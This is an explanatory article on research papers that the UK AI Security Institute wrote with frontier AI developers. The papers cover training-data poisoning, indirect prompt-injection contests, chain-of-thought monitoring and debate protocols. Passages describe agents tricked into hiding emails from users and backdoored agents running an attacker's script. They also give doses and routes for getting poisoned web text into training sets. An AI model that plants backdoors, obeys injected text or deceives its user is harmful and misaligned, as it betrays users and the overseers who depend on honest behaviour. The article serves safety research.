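# Research papers written jointly by the UK AI Security Institute and frontier AI developers

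## The institute, the companies and what counts as a joint paper

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before release, and publish research on how such models fail and how to make them safer. They write some of that research with employees of the companies that build the models, usually called frontier developers, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. AISI can therefore publish a paper with a company and test results on that company's models within a few weeks of each other. On 9 October 2025 it announced a paper written with Anthropic, and on 26 November it published findings from its own tests of Anthropic's Claude models.

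The idea for the institute goes back to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from 2026. Sunak announced the institute that November, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

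Until the summer of 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government then abolished DSIT and moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, as MLex reported in *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The government's page, *AI Security Institute*, now places AISI in the Cabinet Office. The 2025 papers give DSIT email addresses for their AISI authors. When AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* at the end of November, the foot of the web page still named DSIT.

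AISI is well funded for a public research body. A June 2026 version of its *About* page lists a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion. Several of its leaders came from the companies. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led a team at OpenAI. The page also lists Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of two of the papers below, among leaders who had run teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

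### No power to compel

None of this money gives AISI a right of access, and it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Giving it that power would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, and access can lapse, as it did for 17 days in the autumn of 2026.

AISI relies on agreements with developers instead of legal powers. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, for example, the company agrees to give AISI priority technical access to its frontier models. The memorandum sets out how the two parties intend to work together, but it is not legally binding, as Computer Weekly reported. AISI has also worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on their safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing the models. AISI calls these collaborations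 voluntary.

How much the companies reveal is harder to establish. According to the New York Times report in The Star, AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, but AISI claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if the companies discuss methods in general terms and withhold the details of particular models, but neither account is specific enough to tell. Either way, AISI has a practical reason to write papers with company staff, who know firsthand how such models are developed.

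### What makes a paper joint

From here on, a joint paper means a research paper whose author list includes staff of AISI and staff of at least one frontier developer. Anyone can apply this test by reading the first page, but it is crude. A single name from each side is enough, and the names alone show little about who did the work.

AISI's evaluation reports do not count as joint papers. In the spring of 2026 AISI published, under its own name, assessments of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyber attacks. It found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end. A company may have given AISI access to its model for such an assessment, but the findings are AISI's. The word "joint" can be misleading because AISI also uses it for evaluations that it carries out with its US government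 counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), such as their assessment of the Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

A system card is another type of document, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe what the model can do and which safety tests it went through. Developers often cite AISI in these. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a report of the same type from the developer Reflection, describes a security contest that the firm Gray Swan built in partnership with AISI and several companies. Such a passage is evidence that AISI contributed to the test, but the company still decides which outside tests to describe and how.

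The third source of confusion is the large body of research that AISI writes with universities and nonprofits. AISI took ten papers to NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference (AISI, 2025), but a paper published under AISI's name may not involve a company. The best-known paper to be mistaken for joint work with a developer is a study on filtering dangerous material out of training data. AISI wrote it with EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and no frontier developer was among the partners.

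### Experiments and contests

Some joint papers report an experiment the two sides ran together. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an attacker plants documents in the text a language model learns from. The authors come from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. The four core contributors include at least one each from AISI, Anthropic and the Turing Institute.

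A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Both stages use compute, which is computing work measured in arithmetic operations or hours of processor time. Pretraining needs far more of it, so experiments on pretraining are expensive and comparatively rare.

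Souly and colleagues ran their fine-tuning experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. They repeated some of the experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model that outsiders can fine-tune only through OpenAI's online service. For the main experiment, they pretrained their own models from scratch and found that about 250 planted documents were enough to corrupt all of them, whatever their size.

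A public contest involves many more people in the experimental work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that Gray Swan ran with sponsorship from AISI and frontier developers. The contest focused on attacks on AI agents, which are models that act for a user by reading email, editing code or operating a computer. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read during its task, rather than addressing the agent directly. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a spoofed marketing message in the inbox contains instructions to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

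The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use software tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that work through a screen, mouse and keyboard. In each, the participant could fill one slot in the material that the agent reads. To succeed, an attack usually had to do two things at once. The agent had to carry out the harmful action, which a program checked by comparing the agent's commands with the target, and its final answer to the user had to give no sign of what had happened. A prompted judge scored that answer from 0 to 10 against up to three criteria, and each had to score above 7. (Nine scenarios used only one of the two checks.)

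The contest drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (roughly 3 per cent) succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates do not predict what happens to ordinary users, because participants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages real attackers seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could also choose their targets, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the totals. The organisers hid the models' names, so reputation cannot have influenced the attackers much. The seventeenfold difference between the best and worst models is probably meaningful, but the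 order of models with similar rates may not be.

Gray Swan's nine authors led the work. Of the other 22, eleven work at Meta, three each at OpenAI, Anthropic and CAISI, and two at AISI. Amazon also helped to design the scenarios, but none of its staff are authors. The contest continued after the paper came out, with further rounds until August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

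### Positions and proofs

Other joint papers contain no experiment. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), for example, sets out a shared position on one safety method. Many recent models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. A separate automated system can read this text and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave.

The authors give two reasons why this might work. The first is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which can reveal some misbehaviour, though this tendency may not last. The second, stronger reason is that hard tasks require models to write out their reasoning. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text the model produces. A result from a late layer can get back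 to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again, so a long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the written text. The authors concede that people may not be able to understand this text and that it may not contain all the relevant reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues also think the method could stop working. Developers might train models to produce reasoning that looks harmless, or reward only correct answers so heavily that the reasoning drifts away from readable English. New designs might let models reason without writing at all. The researchers recommend that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning remains, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. They make no recommendation on whether developers should show the reasoning to users, because public display could create pressure to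 make it look safe.

Six of the paper's 41 authors worked at AISI and 24 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Amazon, so more than half were employees of frontier developers, the companies the paper advises. That makes the agreement notable, but it does not commit any company to anything. According to a note on the first page, the authors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their institutions.

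Joint work can also be mathematical. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes up an old proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check. Two systems debate an answer in front of a human judge. They split the disputed claim into smaller claims, then split one of those, and so on until the remaining point is simple enough for the judge. For example, a dispute over a large change to a computer program might come down to which version of a library is in use, which a person can settle without reading the program.

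In this scheme, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into claims so hard that the opponent cannot find the false one, even if both debaters know there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover splits the claim into smaller ones, and the estimator only assigns each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it, the prover cannot identify a wrong probability, and the estimator wins.

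The authors prove two results about questions for which a correct "yes" and a correct "no" each have a proof that someone can check in limited time with the help of human judgement. An honest prover can win against any dishonest estimator if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with comparable computing effort, even if the argument is unstable. However, the protocol rejects some true claims, namely those for which every efficient argument is unstable.

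All four papers circulate as preprints, manuscripts that researchers post online without waiting for reviewers and can later replace. An earlier preprint of the debate paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities, the chance that one claim is true given others. Three university researchers, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the mistake and fixed it with a definition that uses the probability of each claim on its own. The corrected version of July 2026 lists them as authors. It lists Irving at another organisation, Resolution, with a note that the work dates from Irving's time at AISI.

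| Paper | Date | Frontier developers with authors | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | June 2025, revised July 2026 | Google DeepMind | Theory |
| Korbak and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | July 2025 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon | Position paper |
| Souly and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | October 2025 | Anthropic | Shared experiment |
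| Dziemian and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | March 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Public contest |

Some people worked on more than one of the papers. Irving co-wrote both the debate paper and the position paper, while Xander Davies of AISI and Javier Rando of Anthropic worked on both the poisoning study and the contest. These working relationships are older than AISI's formal research agreements with two companies. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's agreement in December 2025, which provides for joint publications. The agreement with Microsoft followed in May 2026. According to AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, it covers the testing of high-risk capabilities, safeguards and the way chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations.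 Three of the four papers first appeared before either agreement, and the fourth has no author from Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

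## The poisoned-documents study with Anthropic

Because pretraining uses text from the public web, an attacker can publish text there to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Souly and colleagues studied how much poisoned text an attacker needs and whether that amount grows with model size.

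### A share or a number

Earlier research on pretraining had measured attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. In a 2024 study, for instance, Yiming Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1 per cent of the text. The intuition is that a few bad documents should matter less when a model is trained on more clean text.

If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, poisoning would become less practical as models grew, because larger models are trained on more text. A common rule of thumb, the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount, is about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters is trained on 12 billion tokens, and a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion. For documents as long as those in the joint study, 0.1 per cent of that text is about 7,000 documents for the smaller model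 and 155,000 for the larger one.

But larger models also learn more from each example, which might offset the dilution. Zhang's experiments could not settle the matter because every model was trained on the same amount of text, so an equal share of poisoned documents was also an equal number. Early experiments by Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of AISI led to the idea that the number might matter rather than the share.

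### The main experiment

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, which gave 12 combinations of model size and number of poisoned documents. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, with the same three numbers of poisoned documents, which added another 12 combinations.

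These extra runs matter because the amount of training text otherwise grows with model size. If the quicker learning of larger models just happened to cancel the dilution, changing the amount of text while holding the size fixed should change the result. Since training runs differ by chance, the researchers repeated each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor was a "denial-of-service" attack, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model that learns to predict such documents learns that gibberish follows the trigger.

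The researchers chose a backdoor that produces gibberish over a more harmful one because gibberish is easy to detect at any point in pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers becomes visible only after safety training has taught the model to refuse. Before that training, a model continues whatever text it receives, so it will often continue a harmful request with harmful text even if nobody has poisoned it.

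To detect it, the researchers used perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely options each time. Fluent text has low perplexity and random text has very high perplexity.

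The team had each model continue 300 clean passages, once with the trigger at the end and once without. They measured the attack's success by the difference in perplexity between the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text has visibly degraded by then.

### 250 documents at every size

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, when perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The charts Anthropic published with its account of the study show that 250 documents produced an increase of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 for the other three. With 500 documents, the curves for the four models nearly coincide and end at increases between about 355 and 460.

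The evidence that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough is therefore clearer at 500 documents than at 250. But the exception at 250 counts against the dilution theory. The smallest model was trained on the least clean text, so poison made up the largest share of its data, yet the poison affected it latest and most weakly.

The runs with half and double the data support the same conclusion. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began after about 100 to 125. The team tested three numbers of poisoned documents, and the well-known figure of 250 is the middle one. The minimum for this backdoor is between 100 and 250, and it may differ slightly between model sizes.

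The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, or about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model. The attack worked at least as well on the largest model as on the smallest, although the poisoned share was almost 22 times smaller.

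### Other backdoors and other stages of training

Gibberish is a crude target because the model only has to stop writing coherently. The researchers also tested a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI with saved copies from many points in its training. They resumed training from a copy about halfway through and added examples of the switch. They measured the attack success rate (how often the trigger causes the switch) and checked that the model stayed in English without the trigger and after a similar-looking false one.

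The poisoned share varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent across these runs. Runs with very different shares reached similar success rates once the model had been trained on the same number of poisoned examples.

The share of poisoned examples in each batch made some difference. A model learns in steps, and at each step the training program adjusts the parameters using one batch of examples, in this case 1,024. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up half of a batch instead of a tenth. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of separate adjustments from poisoned examples, so putting many in one batch wastes some of them. This should matter little in a real attack, where a few documents would be spread over a very large amount of text.

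The number 250 does not apply to this set-up. In one test, the team took copies of Pythia from three points in its training and fed them entirely poisoned batches. All three copies learned the switch after about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on. Packing the poisoned examples so tightly inflates that figure, but it still suggests that the number needed is "near-constant" only within one set-up, and can be very different for another behaviour or way of training.

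Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had arranged the poisoned data, even though the attack had started at nearly 100 per cent success in every case. They did not propose a general rule because they had only three arrangements to compare.

The fine-tuning experiments used a more dangerous backdoor. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they were followed by the trigger, in which case it should comply. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, on which the team tested both this backdoor and the switch to German. The German backdoor's success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

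How constant is "near-constant"? The authors ran an automated search for simple equations that fit their results. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, it produced

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Solving for β shows that the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow growth. By this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80 per cent success by only about a sixth. Other equations would fit the data too, as the authors acknowledge, so the formula is a poor basis for predictions far outside the tested range.

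The learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, had a much stronger effect than the amount of clean data. When the team lowered the learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. If all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards erased the backdoor almost completely.

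### What the study did not show

None of these attacks covers every step from a web page to a finished product that misbehaves. The main experiment stopped after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic safety training.

Their limited evidence suggests that backdoors can be easy to remove. In an appendix they describe a small "simulated alignment" test on models with the German backdoor. They trained these models to answer German questions in English, much as safety training teaches a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. The test favoured the defender, though, because the new examples corrected exactly the behaviour that the attacker had planted, which a real developer would not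 know.

The study also leaves open what happens in larger models and with more complicated behaviours. Thirteen billion parameters is small for a frontier model, and a model can learn to output noise far more easily than to insert a subtle flaw into a program. Anthropic acknowledged both limits in its account and added that earlier research had found complicated behaviours harder to plant. AISI was also cautious, writing in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that the work "suggests" poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

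The paper's discussion section says that attacks become easier as models grow, because the attacker's task stays the same size while the body of text they can tamper with expands. This is a reasonable inference from the trend up to 13 billion parameters, but it assumes that the trend continues in larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) more cautiously concludes that the result makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible, but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data.

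### A harder behaviour, after full training

A year after the joint study, a team from Anthropic and its fellowship programme tested whether models could learn a harder backdoor behaviour and keep it through later training. The team included Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the original study. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned each into an agent that works by typing commands into a computer's terminal. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. After the poisoned pretraining, each model went through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

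When the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, the backdoor survived all three stages. The most effective trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which a user might well mention anyway. With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command in 50.9 per cent of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. A rare string of symbols, hidden in material that accompanied the request, worked at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5 per cent of requests.

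The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference. The 92.7 per cent came from documents that stated the rule in plain prose, as if describing how a system works. Documents that showed the behaviour in sample conversations reached 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues think that training on clean data easily overwrites a pattern of response, but leaves a false belief in place because nothing in that data contradicts it.

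Success also rose steeply with model size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the next and 92.7 per cent in the largest. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data were the same for each. The increase therefore shows an effect of model size, but not whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share.

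Hu and colleagues addressed that question more directly in some further runs, where they gave each model an amount of text suited to its size and planted a set number of poisoned documents. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, for the rare-string trigger after all the clean training.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
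|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0 | 0.0 | no run |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | no run | 1.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 20.8 | 0.8 |

With the file-path trigger, 250 documents also gave 0 per cent at all three sizes, so the number that was enough for gibberish was not enough for this attack.

The comparison is not exact because the documents differ in length. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the original dose. But 2,500 of them contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the original dose, and still had almost no effect, so length alone cannot explain the failure.

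With 50,000 documents, the attack worked far better in the middle-sized model than in the smaller or larger one. Neither a fixed share nor a fixed number of poisoned documents would explain that pattern, so these runs don't reveal a new constant either. Chance is a likely explanation, since each figure comes from a single run. Even at the 0.1 per cent dose, with the file-path trigger, results from three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24 to 84 per cent.

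In a separate study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of model size. They planted a preference, such as one for Citroën over Renault, instead of a backdoor in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, pretrained models of every size shifted towards the favoured name by about 19 to 21 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the shift and the largest kept 2.6.

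The two studies may disagree because one planted a general preference and the other a backdoor. Clean fine-tuning data is full of ordinary questions and answers, which may erase a general preference. It rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so the response to that trigger may remain. Neither group has tested this explanation, and until someone does, it is unsafe to assume that the effects of poisoning become either more or less durable as models grow.

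### Getting the documents into the data

An attacker who needs only a small number of documents must still get them into the training data. Anthropic argued that this had always been the real obstacle, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make that page longer. On this view, the finding is more useful to defenders, who had thought such attacks impossible, than to attackers.

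Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted by an automated attacker on a given web page ends up in a training set. Three things have to happen. The page must accept comments (3.4 per cent of pages in their sample had them), the comment must survive the extraction of plain text from the page (71.9 per cent), and the page must pass the developer's filters (5.5 per cent). Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13 per cent. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, the attacker would have to try to comment on about 190,000, which is feasible with automated tools.

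The estimate that makes this attack appear practical combines results from studies that used different kinds of text. Graf and colleagues measured how often short, fluent questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, survived filtering. The documents in the joint study were much longer and consisted largely of random tokens, which filters for language and quality would probably catch more often. Some developers also have a model rewrite their web text before training. In a further test, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but left about two-thirds of the false claims about brands intact. The estimate also relies on simulated comments and one public set of filters, and the companies' own filters may be stricter.

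### When clean data helps the attacker

The claim about fine-tuning has some support. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The planted behaviour was very simple. The model learned to begin its answer to a triggered request with the word "Sure".

Other results confirm that the number of poisoned examples means little without the training settings. For *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), researchers fine-tuned 36 pairs of models on 50 or 100 poisoned examples, using a different learning rate for each model in a pair. Sixteen attacks succeeded, all at the higher rate.

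More surprisingly, clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy responded in German to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

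The researchers suggest that a model needs clean examples of the number task, without the name, to connect the German responses to the name in particular. If every example contains both the task and the name, the data doesn't show which one triggers the German. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

In their fine-tuning data, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model refused, for every poisoned request. Because this ratio was constant, only the amount of unrelated, harmless data varied independently. Their experiments therefore show that unrelated data does little to dilute a backdoor, but not that clean data in general has no effect on one.

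The share of poisoned data does matter for a different kind of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how corrupted text lowers a model's general quality without a trigger. They found that poisoning raises a model's perplexity on clean text, relative to a clean model, by roughly C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the data. In a simple theory, a would be 2, because a little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss is flat near the best solution, so the damage grows with the square of that movement. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to the outsized influence of rare, extreme examples. An attacker who wants to lower a model's general quality must therefore still poison a large enough share of its training data.

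At the end of 2026, the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a simple backdoor still appears nearly constant across model sizes, as long as the training settings stay fixed and the model is tested before safety training. For pretraining, the evidence still comes mainly from the original 72 models. Hu and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and Graf and colleagues up to 1.3 billion, so neither tested models larger than those in the joint paper. The figure of 250 documents did not hold for the one complex behaviour on which Hu and colleagues tried it. Such behaviours may still require a fixed number of documents, but nobody has found that number, and it is probably in the thousands or higher.

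### Defences

Anthropic points out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. How much this helps depends on whether the developer can find a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions.

Current filters do not reliably detect poisoned data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several detection methods on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones, where poison is far easier to find than in pretraining data. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and even the best missed the majority. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a more promising filter that looks for patterns shared by many suspicious examples and does not need to know in advance how much of the data is poisoned. However, it works on pairs of images and text,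 and the paper warns that it can also remove harmless data.

A developer who has labelled examples of the backdoor in action is in a better position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of up to ten strings that all had to appear together. Defenders needed about as many labelled examples to learn to recognise the trigger as attackers needed to plant it. This suggests that a more complicated trigger would not let an attacker evade a developer who has such examples. But the labels are hard to get, because a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no reason to collect them.

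Training on clean data after the attack gives mixed results. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that the same kind of training barely changed the attack's success rate in their agents. Both groups used Anthropic's public data on harmless answers, which may do more to correct a model's conversation than the commands it types into a terminal.

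Graf and colleagues recommend acting earlier to keep poisoned text out of training data. Developers could strip comments from web pages before training, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of the same page over time to spot newly added text. Website owners could require people to log in before they comment.

Hu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee clean data, and consider it more practical to watch what an agent does. The agent must eventually issue the harmful command, whatever the trigger looks like. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, limit its permissions, or require a person to approve risky commands.

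## The training-data filtering study with EleutherAI

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, examines what a developer can gain by removing text from training data. It came out two months before Souly and colleagues' study of what an attacker can add to training data. AISI staff wrote *Deep Ignorance* with the nonprofit EleutherAI and without a frontier developer, so it shows what AISI's research looks like when no company takes part. Seven of its ten authors list AISI as an affiliation, two of them alongside the University of Oxford, and the other three list EleutherAI. Five of the seven, Tomek Korbak, Robert Kirk, Xander Davies, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, also co-wrote joint papers with company staff.

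### Safeguards that come off

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen users' requests and the model's answers, and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model loses these controls once people have downloaded it. The remaining safeguards are those trained into the model's parameters, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker can remove them with further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo existing protections against such tampering within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often far fewer.

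A likely reason is that safety training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to uncover it. If the model had never learned the material, the attacker would have to teach the model that material. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed text on a dangerous subject from the training data before pretraining began.

### How the filter works

The study concerned biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers used "proxy" knowledge, which is fairly harmless in itself but overlaps with what that person would need to know. They took it from WMDP, a public benchmark that comes with 24,453 scientific papers on these topics and 66,360 on general biology.

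The first stage of the filter uses a list of terms. The team used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to extract specialised terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers and then check that each was relevant. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178. A program then searched for these terms in about 410 million documents, the bulk of the training text. Roughly 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. Searching for fixed strings takes little compute and needs no AI model.

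On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98 per cent of the proxy documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were about the subject. The second stage is meant to identify the wrongly flagged documents so that they stay in the training data. It uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. Some of these were papers rewritten as lectures, exams or news articles, so that the classifier would recognise the subject outside scientific prose. The team removed any document that the classifier gave more than about a 1 per cent probability of containing proxy knowledge. They set the threshold this low because they were more concerned about missing dangerous text than about losing harmless text.

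The paper compares two main filters. The "strong" filter removes every document that the list flags, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter is identical in the main phase but adds the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 5 per cent.

Filtering was cheap compared with training. The team estimated the compute for one training run as

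8.32 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (6.86 billion) and D the number of tokens (550 billion). This gives about 3.14 × 10²² operations. Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the text took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83 per cent as much, and about half of that went on generating examples for the classifier. The percentage should be lower for larger models, because the cost of filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model that learns from it.

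### What the filtered models knew

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using donated, rented and public computing. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more science and more examples of following instructions. That is about 80 tokens per parameter, four times the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount used in the main poisoning experiment. The team replaced the text it removed so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained for equally long.

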